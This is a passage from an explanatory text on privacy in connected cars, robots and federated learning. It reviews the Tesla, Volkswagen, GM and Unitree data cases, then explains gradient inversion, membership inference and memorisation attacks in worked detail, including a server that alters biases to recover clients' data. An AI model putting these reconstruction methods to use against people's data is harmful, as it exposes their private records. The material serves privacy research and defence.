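Tesla's privacy notice said that camera recordings "remain anonymous". But seven former employees said their labelling software could show where a recording was made, which could reveal an owner's home. Labellers don't need the location to mark objects such as garden hoses, so Tesla could have removed it without harming their work.

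Reuters contacted more than 300 former Tesla employees, and just over a dozen answered, all anonymously. Some of them said they had seen sharing only for work purposes. Reuters obtained none of the images and could not establish how widespread the practice was. Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. US senators Markey and Blumenthal then asked the company, in their *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings*, why its safeguards had failed and whether executives had known.

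### Volkswagen's open storage

Cars also send telemetry, a stream of readings about their own condition and position. In December 2024 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left such data on about 800,000 electric cars accessible online for months. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) reports that the cars were Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Škodas, and that the data included precise locations for 460,000 of them. heise online reported 9.5 terabytes of event data and over 600,000 items of customer data, some with email addresses, dates of birth and home addresses.

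A whistleblower had alerted *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. According to the slides for Flüpke and Kreil's *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), the club's researchers used standard tools to list Volkswagen's web addresses and search them for forgotten pages. They then requested a heap dump, a copy of everything a running program holds in memory, which can include the passwords and keys the program uses to reach other systems.

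For some brands, the stored coordinates had six decimal places, a resolution of about 10 centimetres. A car's satellite receiver is usually accurate only to within a few metres, but that is enough to tell which building someone visited. Journalists used the data to trace a mayor from the town hall to his physiotherapist, and another driver to his father's retirement home and then to the barracks where he worked. Motor1's *Electric car location data leaked* also mentions 35 Hamburg police cars, as well as drivers at the US air base at Ramstein.

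Cariad blamed a misconfiguration in two applications and fixed it on 26 November 2024, the day the club reported it, according to CyberInsider's *VW suffers major breach exposing location of 800000 electric vehicles*. The company stressed that no passwords or payment details had leaked. That is weak reassurance, because customers cannot change a year of past journeys the way they can change a password. Cariad also said it collected the data to improve charging and software, according to Dataconomy's *Your VW electric car might have been tracked for months* (2024). Studying charging requires battery levels, temperatures and times, but it does not seem to require the exact position of each parked car.

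### Driving data as a product

General Motors (GM) sold its customers' data deliberately, so better security would not have protected them. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar service and Smart Driver feature. It also alleged that GM used Smart Driver to collect precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles, and sold the data without drivers' consent. According to The Auto Wire's *FTC Bars GM From Sharing Driver Data With Insurers*, GM often recorded data every few seconds, including hard braking, speeds above 80 mph and late-night trips. The buyers included LexisNexis and Verisk, data brokers that compile reports on drivers for insurers.

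GM stopped sharing data with both brokers in March 2024, after press reports, and then closed Smart Driver. The company settled the FTC's case, so the allegations never went to trial. The FTC made the order final on 14 January 2026 with its main terms largely unchanged, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC finalizes GM OnStar order over geolocation data practices*.

The order bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that covers such brokers. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. US customers can ask GM for a copy of their data and request its deletion, but this doesn't erase what a broker or insurer has already received.

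### What the Unitree G1 sends

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot with a base price of about $13,500. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of its messages to outside servers. Because the robot encrypts these messages, the researchers intercepted them at the encryption function inside the robot. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes on the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the state of its motion, voice and vision services, and its memory and processor use.

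The researchers call the robot a covert surveillance node, which is a stronger claim than these measurements support. Sound, video and laser scans circulate on the robot's internal network, and it has software for streaming video to the cloud, but the researchers say they could not confirm that any such recordings were uploaded. They also give a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection, while a 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages only about 120 bits per second. The higher figure could reflect a brief burst or other traffic, but the researchers do not explain the difference. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the paper recommends the kind of defences that the company develops.

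Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only when the owner sets up and authorises the connection, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Once connected, they may send basic information, such as a serial number and "health status", to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without permission.

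The captured reports look much like "health status" data, so the two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest. They differ on the location of the servers, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues place in China, and on whether owners knowingly agreed to the reports. Connecting a robot to wi-fi is weak evidence that its owner agreed to a status report every five minutes.

The Czech Technical University's robotics institute (CIIRC CTU) cautions in *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* that the public evidence comes mainly from two 2025 studies, which nobody has repeated at scale across firmware versions. It adds that even joint and motion readings can reveal routines and a building's layout if collected for long enough. Security questions about Unitree's G1 were still unresolved when the company showed the robot at the IFA trade fair in 2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1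 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026).

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not name Unitree or any other robot maker in its notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), although that article repeats a claim that the FCC put Unitree on its national security list. Since July 2026, the notice has blocked new equipment authorisations for all foreign-produced advanced robots unless the Department of War exempts them. It cites the risk that hostile actors could use the robots' data for surveillance, but makes no finding about what the G1 sends.

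### Why removing names is rarely enough

Cariad described the exposed car data as pseudonymised, meaning that a code replaced the owner's name. Much of it could still be linked to names and addresses elsewhere in the leak. Location traces can identify people even without such a link. A car parked outside one house at night and one office on weekdays probably belongs to the only person who lives at the first address and works at the second.

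In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) measured how easily location records can single out a person. They used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with each position known only to the nearest phone mast and the nearest hour. Four points picked at random from a person's trace were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the records coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

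To link a unique trace to a named person, an attacker also has to know four times and places where that person was, perhaps from social media posts, receipts or having worked in the same office. An attacker could easily know that much about a colleague, a former partner or a public figure. Volkswagen's coordinates were also far more precise than locations based on the nearest phone mast.

Home video is also hard to anonymize, because blurring faces leaves family photographs, letters and unusual possessions visible. Some of the Tesla employees shared a clip of a garage that held a white submersible Lotus from a 1977 James Bond film. The car belonged to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, so deleting names and blurring faces would not have hidden whose garage it was.

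### Why operators collect, and how they could collect less

Operators have a good reason to want raw recordings, because the situations that confuse a model are often rare. Suppose a dangerous road situation occurs once in 10 million kilometres. A test car that drives 100,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once a century, while a million customer cars, each driving 12,000 kilometres a year, would meet it 1,200 times a year. The Tesla garage clips served a similar purpose. Cars on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had trouble backing out of garages and were confused by shadows and garden hoses. Labellers marked the objects in garage videos, and Tesla eventually fixed the problem.

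Safety investigators need recordings too. After a crash, a log of what the car's sensors detected and what its software did may be the only way to tell a software fault from a driver's mistake. If the operator deletes all recordings within a day, investigators may lose that evidence, including any that implicates the operator.

Neither purpose requires keeping everything. The operator can send each car a description of what it needs, such as a sudden stop while reversing, and the car can search its own recordings and upload only matching clips, cropped to the relevant object. This takes computing power on the device, and engineers can't later search the discarded recordings for something they hadn't thought to request. The selected clips can still be sensitive. A robot vacuum that uploads only what it fails to recognise will tend to upload unusual scenes, and some of those will be private.

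Deleting data sooner leaves less for a thief or a curious employee to find. If Cariad had deleted positions after 30 days, the open store would have held at most a month of anyone's journeys. A month is still long enough to identify most drivers, so short retention does not make the data anonymous. Operators can keep crash recordings longer under a separate rule that gives fewer people access. Deleting recordings from the central store does not remove screenshots already shared in private chats.

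A signed agreement does not always mean that everyone affected gave informed consent. The Roomba testers signed agreements that left out the fact they would have cared about most, and a single tester signed for everyone in the home. A Tesla owner who sued over the shared footage had accepted an arbitration clause, so a judge sent his case to arbitration. The judge also sent the claims of his one-year-old son, who had agreed to nothing, to arbitration because they were too closely tied to his father's, according to Scarcella in *US judge says Tesla privacy case belongs in arbitration, not court*.

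A useful consent request would tell people who will look at the pictures, in which country, for how long, and who may buy the data. It would also let them refuse without losing the product's main functions. Volkswagen's customers could stop the collection only by switching off their cars' online functions.

People outside the household never see the request for consent. The Dutch data protection authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which films the surroundings of a parked car, and found that passers-by did not know about the recording. The authority held the owners legally responsible, not Tesla, and imposed no fine after the company changed the feature. The headlights now pulse to warn people that the car may be filming, but passers-by still have no way to refuse.

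## Reconstructing private data from model updates

Federated learning avoids a central store of recordings, but how much privacy clients gain depends on whether the server can reconstruct their data from a model update. In the emoji example, the server could recover client A's private average of 10. Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training examples from a model update. For some neural networks it takes little more than division, while for others even well-tuned attacks produce only noise.

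### How one neuron can reveal its input

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the input numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, sums the results, and adds one more parameter called the bias. Many networks then apply a rule called ReLU, under which the neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. An input activates the neuron if the total is positive.

Take the input x = (0.2, 0.7), which could be the brightness of two pixels. The neuron's total is

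z = w₁ · 0.2 + w₂ · 0.7 + b

Let c be the rate at which the loss rises as z rises. Increasing the bias b by a small amount increases z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is c. Increasing w₁ by that amount increases z by 0.2 times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is 0.2c. Likewise, the gradient for w₂ is 0.7c. The weight gradient is therefore c · x. If c is 0.5, the weight gradient is (0.10, 0.35) and the bias gradient is 0.5. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (0.2, 0.7), the exact input. c cancels out, so its value isn't needed. If the client sends a model update after one step instead of a gradient, the learning rate cancels out too.

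Clients usually average the gradient over a batch of several examples, and then the division works only for a neuron that a single example activates. Suppose the batch also contains (0.6, 0.1). Neuron 1 responds only to the first example, with c = 0.5 as before. Neuron 2 responds to both, with c = 0.4 for the first example and 0.2 for the second. (These values already include the averaging.)

| Neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
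|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0.10, 0.35) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Neuron 2 | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.6 | (0.33, 0.5) |
| Neuron 2, after subtracting the first example | (0.12, 0.02) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.1) |

Neuron 2's ratio is at first a mixture that matches neither example. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) separates such mixtures by subtraction. The server runs the example it recovered from neuron 1 through its own copy of the model and finds that this example contributed (0.08, 0.28) to neuron 2's weight gradient and 0.4 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves only the second example's contribution, so dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers the second example.

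To calculate that contribution, the server needs the example's label, such as "cat", because the loss depends on it. The server tries every possible label and keeps the one that predicts the bias gradient it observed. It can also use this test to detect mixtures of examples, because no label fits them. Subtracting a mixture as if it were a real example would corrupt every later recovery.

In a larger batch, each subtraction can leave other neurons with just one unknown example, so one recovery can lead to another. The process stops when every remaining neuron has at least two unknown examples. The idea comes from LT codes, which rebuild missing pieces of a transmitted message in the same way.

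### What a passive server recovered

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the method on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. An honest-but-curious server, which they call passive, recovered the following shares of a client's batch from a single gradient:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
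| Phone motion-sensor readings | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The abstract gives the ImageNet result as 94–100% at batch sizes up to 128. An earlier attack without subtraction recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even though its server had altered the model.

The attack depends on neurons that rarely activate. If a random half of all inputs activated each neuron, the chance that exactly one of 100 examples activated a given neuron would be about 1 in 10²⁸, and the attack would almost never be able to start. In practice, some neurons activate only for unusual inputs. In one batch of 256 images, five passes of recovery and subtraction removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, for a total of 61, before the process stalled. The images recovered first were atypical, for example unusually dark. People whose data differs from everyone else's may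 therefore be the most exposed to this attack, just as they are the easiest targets for some backdoors.

The attack works only if the network begins with a fully connected ReLU layer and the client uses FedSGD, sending one gradient per round. The server must also have access to that client's individual gradient, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging and networks that begin with other kinds of layers to future work.

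Two details of the experiments may overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The experiments used random first-layer weights, which a model has only at the start of training, although the abstract describes the passive server's target as "an honestly trained network". They also used 64-bit numbers, while training usually uses shorter ones, whose rounding errors could build up over repeated subtractions.

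Other work suggests that taking several local steps does not reliably protect the data. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes another passive attack on ReLU layers. The weight gradient is the product of two unknown tables, one holding the inputs and the other the value of c for each neuron and example. ReLU makes about half the entries in the second table zero, so the attack searches for the split that gives that table the most zeros. It recovered all the test batches of 150 small photographs almost exactly with 4,000 neurons per layer, and 41% of batches of 100 with 1,000 neurons. It also recovered 92% of batches of 150 from federated averaging updates after 15 passes over the client's data, although by a looser standard of image quality.

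### Searching for an input that fits

A server can also attack by trial and error, which doesn't require a particular first layer. In the emoji example, it might guess that client A's average is 7. That guess would produce a gradient of −5, but the observed gradient is −8, so the server raises the guess until it reaches 10 and the gradients match.

For an image, the attacker usually starts from random noise, calculates the gradient that the noise would have produced, and adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. A common version of the search looks for the x that minimises

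1 − cos(g(x), g\*) + λ · TV(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient that the candidate image x would produce, g\* is the gradient the client sent, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled images. The constant λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), using a small, simple image network. Geiping and colleagues made the main improvement in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They compared gradients by angle and added the total-variation term, which let them reconstruct larger images from deeper networks.

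A search can recover the true data only if other data would produce a different gradient. Client A has ten text samples that average 10 emoji each. Ten samples with 10 emoji each would produce the same gradient as five with none and five with 20, so no search could tell which set Client A holds. A neural network's gradient contains far more numbers, but larger batches create a similar ambiguity.

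Local training steps make the search harder because the server has only the model it sent and the model that came back, not the versions in between. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, approximate the missing versions with two estimated ones and average the gradients there. On small photographs, this improved image quality by 4.65 decibels over an earlier method, roughly cutting the squared pixel error to a third. They assume that the server already has the labels and has access to each client's update separately.

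### Why modern image models seem to resist

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against the threat in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, which they have since revised. They tested the search method with an honest-but-curious server and concluded that reconstruction is improbable for modern image models in their normal configurations.

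Most of the tests were made easy for the attacker. The client trained on one image and took one local step, and the attacker knew the label. Each attack was repeated many times with different settings, on images chosen because they seemed easy to reconstruct. On full-size ImageNet photographs, only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch turned that picture almost entirely into noise. The other four gave at most faint traces of colour.

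A failed attack could simply mean that the search was poor. To check this, Valadi and colleagues built a probe for an experimenter who already has the true image. It works as follows:

1. Start with random noise and blend in the true image in small steps, until only the true image remains.
2. At regular points along this path, measure how much the next step towards the true image would reduce the mismatch between gradients.
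3. At the same points, try ten random steps of equal length, and note whether any of them reduces the mismatch more.
4. Repeat with different noise, and calculate how often a random step won.

A rate near 0 means the gradient favours the true image over the random alternatives, while a rate near 1 means an attacker starting from noise has no useful direction to follow. The whole probe takes about a tenth as much computation as a single attack.

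Valadi and colleagues applied it to three object detectors, which a car or robot might use to find pedestrians or obstacles in a picture. The results depended on batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current input, while in inference mode it uses fixed values stored earlier.

| Detector | How often a random step won, training mode | How often a random step won, inference mode | Reconstruction |
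|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% | Faint but visible, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% | None |
| DETR | 91% | 91% | None |

Developers normally train YOLOv8 in training mode, so its one failure came from an unusual configuration. RetinaNet and DETR resisted reconstruction even though they usually keep their normalisation values fixed. The researchers think training mode helps because the input changes the normalisation and everything calculated after it, which makes the gradient harder to trace back to the input.

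The probe can indicate that an attack is unlikely to work, but it cannot show that one will succeed. On small photographs, a random step beat the true direction only 1% of the time for the ConvNeXt-T classifier, yet attacks on that model still failed. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the rate was 0 for every model, so the probe could not distinguish resistant models from vulnerable ones. The ImageNet conclusion therefore rests on failed attacks against one target image, which the researchers chose from five candidates because it was the most vulnerable on Swin-T.

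Valadi and colleagues exclude active servers and attackers who use a learned image prior, a separate model trained to capture what similar pictures look like. The second exclusion matters because an earlier attack, GradViT, used such a prior to reconstruct 224-by-224-pixel images from vision transformers, a type of model that resisted reconstruction in the new tests. The researchers also warn that many medical-imaging networks are small, work at low resolution and resemble the models that proved vulnerable in their tests. An older design of that kind leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 small photographs.

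Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software and so benefits if customers consider the technology safe. But the researchers published their attack code and were open about these limits.

### Two results about different models

These findings are compatible because the attacks use different methods on different models. The attack that recovers nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs divides gradients from a fully connected layer, while the one that fails on two photographs searches for a matching image in models that start with other kinds of layers. Valadi and colleagues leave out attacks by direct calculation, which they say typically require the server to modify the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that the server does not need to modify a model that already starts with a fully connected layer.

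Modern image models rarely feed a picture directly into a fully connected layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons reading a 224-by-224 colour photograph this way would need about 150 million weights, many times the number in the models that phones train. Image models instead begin by applying the same small set of weights to many patches of the picture, so each weight's gradient mixes contributions from all those patches. The 94–100% figure is therefore weak evidence about a camera app that uses such a model.

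Models for tables of numbers, such as medical records or sensor readings, often begin with a fully connected layer because they have few inputs, so the failed searches on photographs are not evidence that these models are safe. An operator can tell which situation applies by checking its model's first layer, how many examples go into each update, and whether the server sees individual updates.

### What changes when the server cheats

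A passive server depends on some neurons happening to respond to only one example, but an active server can make this happen. Lowering a neuron's bias ensures that only the most extreme inputs activate it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases so that some neurons would respond to one example, others to two, and others to more, in proportions that help the subtraction continue. For batches of 300 ImageNet photographs, this raised recovery from 12% to 98% without any sample of similar data. When the server could tune the biases on one batch of similar data, it recovered whole batches of 512 motion-sensor readings.

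Reconstructed tables are harder for an attacker to check than reconstructed images. A person can see that a reconstructed face is wrong, but a false record of someone's age, job and income can look just like a true one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an attack that verifies its own results.

In this attack, the server gives every first-layer neuron the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds to the records whose weighted total exceeds its threshold, and the thresholds divide the client's data into slices. After some rescaling, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's, which leaves only the contribution of the records in the slice between them, or zero if the slice is empty. In the next round, the server divides each occupied slice further and uses an algebraic test to check whether it has separated every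 record in the slice.

In one test, a client trained on 2,048 records from a US income dataset all at once. The attacking server recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all by the twelfth. It needed to know only the range of each input, such as the lowest and highest possible age. An earlier attack by the same group recovered nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 false ones, which the attacker could not distinguish from the correct ones.

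A server can attack a hospital over 12 rounds if the hospital takes part in every one, but it can rarely do this to a phone, which may contribute only once. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs only one round, so it can also be used against a phone if the phone's model has a suitable first layer.

Active attacks also leave evidence, because the client receives the altered model. Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the parameters they receive without checking them. A client that did check would find a first layer of 1,000 neurons with identical weights, which ordinary training would almost never produce. A client can also refuse any model whose structure differs from the one its owner agreed to. Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that clients can detect such tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients.

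Detection is harder when the server changes only the biases, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report no test of whether a client would notice such a change. Detection is also harder in the first round, when the parameters are random and the client has no earlier version to compare them with.

Whoever runs the check must also be independent of the attacker. A hospital can write its own software to compare each new model with the last one, or to test the new model on its own patients' records before training. A phone user normally runs the operator's app, and a dishonest operator could remove the check. A built-in check would still help against an intruder who has taken over the training server but cannot change the app.

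### The Swedish hospital pilot

Concern about such leaks has affected at least one real project. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They planned to use federated learning, with a central server combining the weights from each partner. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project.

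In autumn 2022 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised the partners on how data protection law applied, and it published its conclusions in March 2023. IMY wrote in its *English Summary* that it would be "possible, albeit cumbersome" for either healthcare provider to obtain personal data from the other. It therefore considered that sharing what the models had learned would disclose patient data. Patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether any exception applied. IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data.

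Valadi and colleagues report that the partners did not extend the project as a result. They describe the danger IMY identified as gradient inversion, but IMY's full report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a different threat. In that report, the attacker is the other healthcare provider, which would use the finished shared model and its own training data. The report names membership inference and model inversion (adjusting a patient's details until the model gives a chosen answer). The partners estimated that such an attack would take specialist knowledge and a few weeks' work, and might still fail. Nobody demonstrated the attack on patients, because the project did not use real personal data.

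The report's evidence for model inversion is weak. It rests on the assumption that if the model predicts readmission with near certainty, the details entered probably belong to someone in the training data. But a good model should also make a near-certain prediction for a very ill patient who wasn't in the training data.

IMY said that its finding did not automatically apply to other forms of federated learning, and it suggested ways to reduce the risk, including simpler models, less training and differential privacy.

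Valadi and colleagues write that the Swedish regulatory position has since shifted, and that federated learning now counts as a way to share data responsibly if the partners assess the specific risks. Their source is *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), a report by a government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology in public administration (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen). The inquiry is separate from IMY, so its report does not show that IMY has changed its own assessment.

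The new research on images does not settle the hospitals' case either, because their model used tables of patient details. If the model began with a fully connected layer, as such models often do, the central server may have been a greater risk than the other healthcare provider, because the server received each partner's weights separately. IMY did not examine who was legally responsible for that server.

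## What a trained shared model reveals about its training data

The Swedish regulator was concerned that one of the two healthcare providers could attack the finished shared model. In a fleet, every device holds a copy of the released model, so any device owner may be able to do the same.

### Testing for one record

Membership inference means working out whether a given record or person was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. If a clinic trained a model only on its cancer patients, proving that someone's record was in the data reveals that person's diagnosis.

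Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so the simplest attack flags every record with a low loss. But "see you tomorrow" has a low loss in any keyboard model, whoever typed it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record against its own expected losses. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, half of them with the record and half without, and calculates

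Λ = p(loss | record in training) / p(loss | record not in training)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of membership. This is called the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. In practice, the attacker rescales the model's confidence so that the values roughly follow a bell curve, and then needs only a mean and a spread for each case.

Suppose models trained without a certain message give it an average loss of 3.0, and models trained with it give 2.0. Both sets of losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The keyboard's actual model gives a loss of 2.0, which is 7.4 times as likely if the message was in the training data as if it was not. But if only 0.2% of the messages under suspicion were in the data, the odds that this one was start at 1 to 499, and multiplying them by 7.4 raises the probability to only about 1.5%.

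When an attacker tests many messages, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of those messages were in the training data. To wrongly flag only 1% of the messages that were not in the data, the attacker must flag only those on which the model's loss is below 1.84, which catches 37% of the messages that were. If these rates held for every message, a test of 100,000 messages, 200 of them from the training data, would flag 74 correctly and 998 wrongly, so about 7% of the flags would be correct. If half the messages came from the training data, 97% would be.

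Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report how many training examples an attack correctly identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Average accuracy can hide the difference between a dangerous attack and a useless one. An attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest is right 50.05% of the time, the same average as an attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. On a standard image classifier, the simple loss test was right 59% of the time but identified essentially no training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Their own attack, LiRA, was right 64% of the time and identified 8.4% of the training images at that rate.

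### Large models that see each text once

LiRA needs many extra models, which few attackers could afford to train at the size of a modern language model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker with a large budget could achieve. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

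When a model saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Repeating texts helped the attacker. For one small model, the AUC was 0.74 after training twice on half the data, compared with 0.62 after training once on all of it.

Many other studies compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer topics. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of initial training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data except for the passages that the inserted documents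 replaced.

Training on a document once left a measurable trace. Among documents the model had not seen before, the inserted one gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the attack caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.2% of candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99 in 100 flags would be wrong. The attack also used a perfect comparison model, which a real attacker would not have. Tests without a comparison model caught at most 1.6% of inserted documents, barely better than guessing.

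These averages hide large differences between kinds of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind, they identified 5.5% of full-length scientific papers but 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Messages typed on phones are also short, so the low overall figure gives keyboard users little reassurance. Both studies tested models of up to about a billion parameters, and Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack when the amount of training data stayed the same.

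### Small datasets and repeated records

Membership inference works much better when a company fine-tunes a finished model on a small dataset, often going through the data several times. If the original model is public, the attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with it.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests whether a text was used in fine-tuning by looking only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Fine-tuning on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct token even there. The score is the total rise in the correct tokens' log-probability at those places divided by the total fall. If the log-probabilities at three such places changed by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score would be 0.8/0.2 = 4. The attacker needs to run each text only once through the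 original model and once through the fine-tuned one.

This attack identified 99.0% of the training texts, at a 1% false-positive rate, when tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on news articles. The detection rate fell to 17.6% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so LoRA reduces the risk but does not remove it. On a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the best attack in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) identified 17% and 33% of the training texts in two medical datasets.

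Repetition has a similar effect during initial training. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times, and the share they detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each repeated group had only about a hundred pairs. They still give operators a reason to remove duplicates and limit how often one person's text enters training, since an email signature or home address may appear in hundreds of messages from the same user.

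### Groups, people and clients

Property inference means learning something about the training data as a whole. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a classifier trained on bitcoin logs could reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had patches for two well-known processor flaws. An attacker could use that information without identifying any one record.

The OLMo experiment suggests that a model can reveal the kind of text it learned from more clearly than the individual documents. Banaei and colleagues inserted text into the training data, most of it from scientific papers. Papers they had not inserted also became more likely under the new model, by 0.042 on their log-probability scale. Being in the data added only another 0.023. Anyone who tests a paper without comparing it with similar papers from outside the training data could therefore wrongly conclude that the model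 was trained on that paper.

An attacker can also combine evidence from several documents. For an 80% chance of detecting that the training had included a set of documents, the test needed 13 matched pairs with the near-perfect comparison model and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage. A person who supplied dozens of messages may therefore be much more exposed than a test on any one message would suggest. But one person's messages share topics and style, so the attacker would need similar messages from people who did not contribute for comparison.

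Source inference means working out which client supplied a record. The finished model combines all the clients' work, so it rarely reveals the source on its own. A server that sees individual model updates can apply each one separately to the shared model and measure the loss on the record. If three hospitals' versions give losses of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the second hospital probably supplied it. When there are only two clients, as with the Swedish providers, each can identify the source without seeing the other's updates. It can rule out its own records, so if another record was in the training data, the other client must have supplied it.

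### What older versions add

Clients in federated learning receive intermediate models during training. The owner of a device may be able to save every version, and old versions help an attacker.

The trace of a record is strongest soon after the model trains on it. Banaei and colleagues saved their model every 1,000 steps and found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their highest measured effect by the end of training. A hijacker who had saved the right intermediate model would have had a better chance of finding traces of those documents than one who had only the final model.

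Second, an older version can serve as the comparison model, and it works best when the two versions differ by little except the data in question. The OLMo checkpoint from before the final 50 billion tokens raised the AUC to only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the near-perfect comparison. In the fine-tuning attack, the two versions differed only by training on a small dataset, and detection was almost complete. In the extreme case, the versions differ by a single client's data, and *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) used such a difference to recover typed words from Gboard's federated training. More frequent releases correct faults sooner, but each new version then adds fewer people's data, which can make that data easier to detect.

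### Getting the text itself out

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's parameters store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce it. An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training data, which is called membership inference, may still be unable to extract it. LiRA, a membership inference attack, ranked texts by how likely they were to be in the training data of one of Hayes and colleagues' models. Of the top 1,000, 713 really were. To have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts.

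To measure memorisation, researchers plant a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, rank the canary against all the other secrets they could have planted, in order of how likely the model considers them, and calculate

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small set of news articles and trained a model on them. The model ranked the planted number as the most likely of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, so its exposure, a measure of memorization based on that rank, was about 30, the maximum. In another test, they added one sentence containing a social security number to the training data. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the model completed the number.

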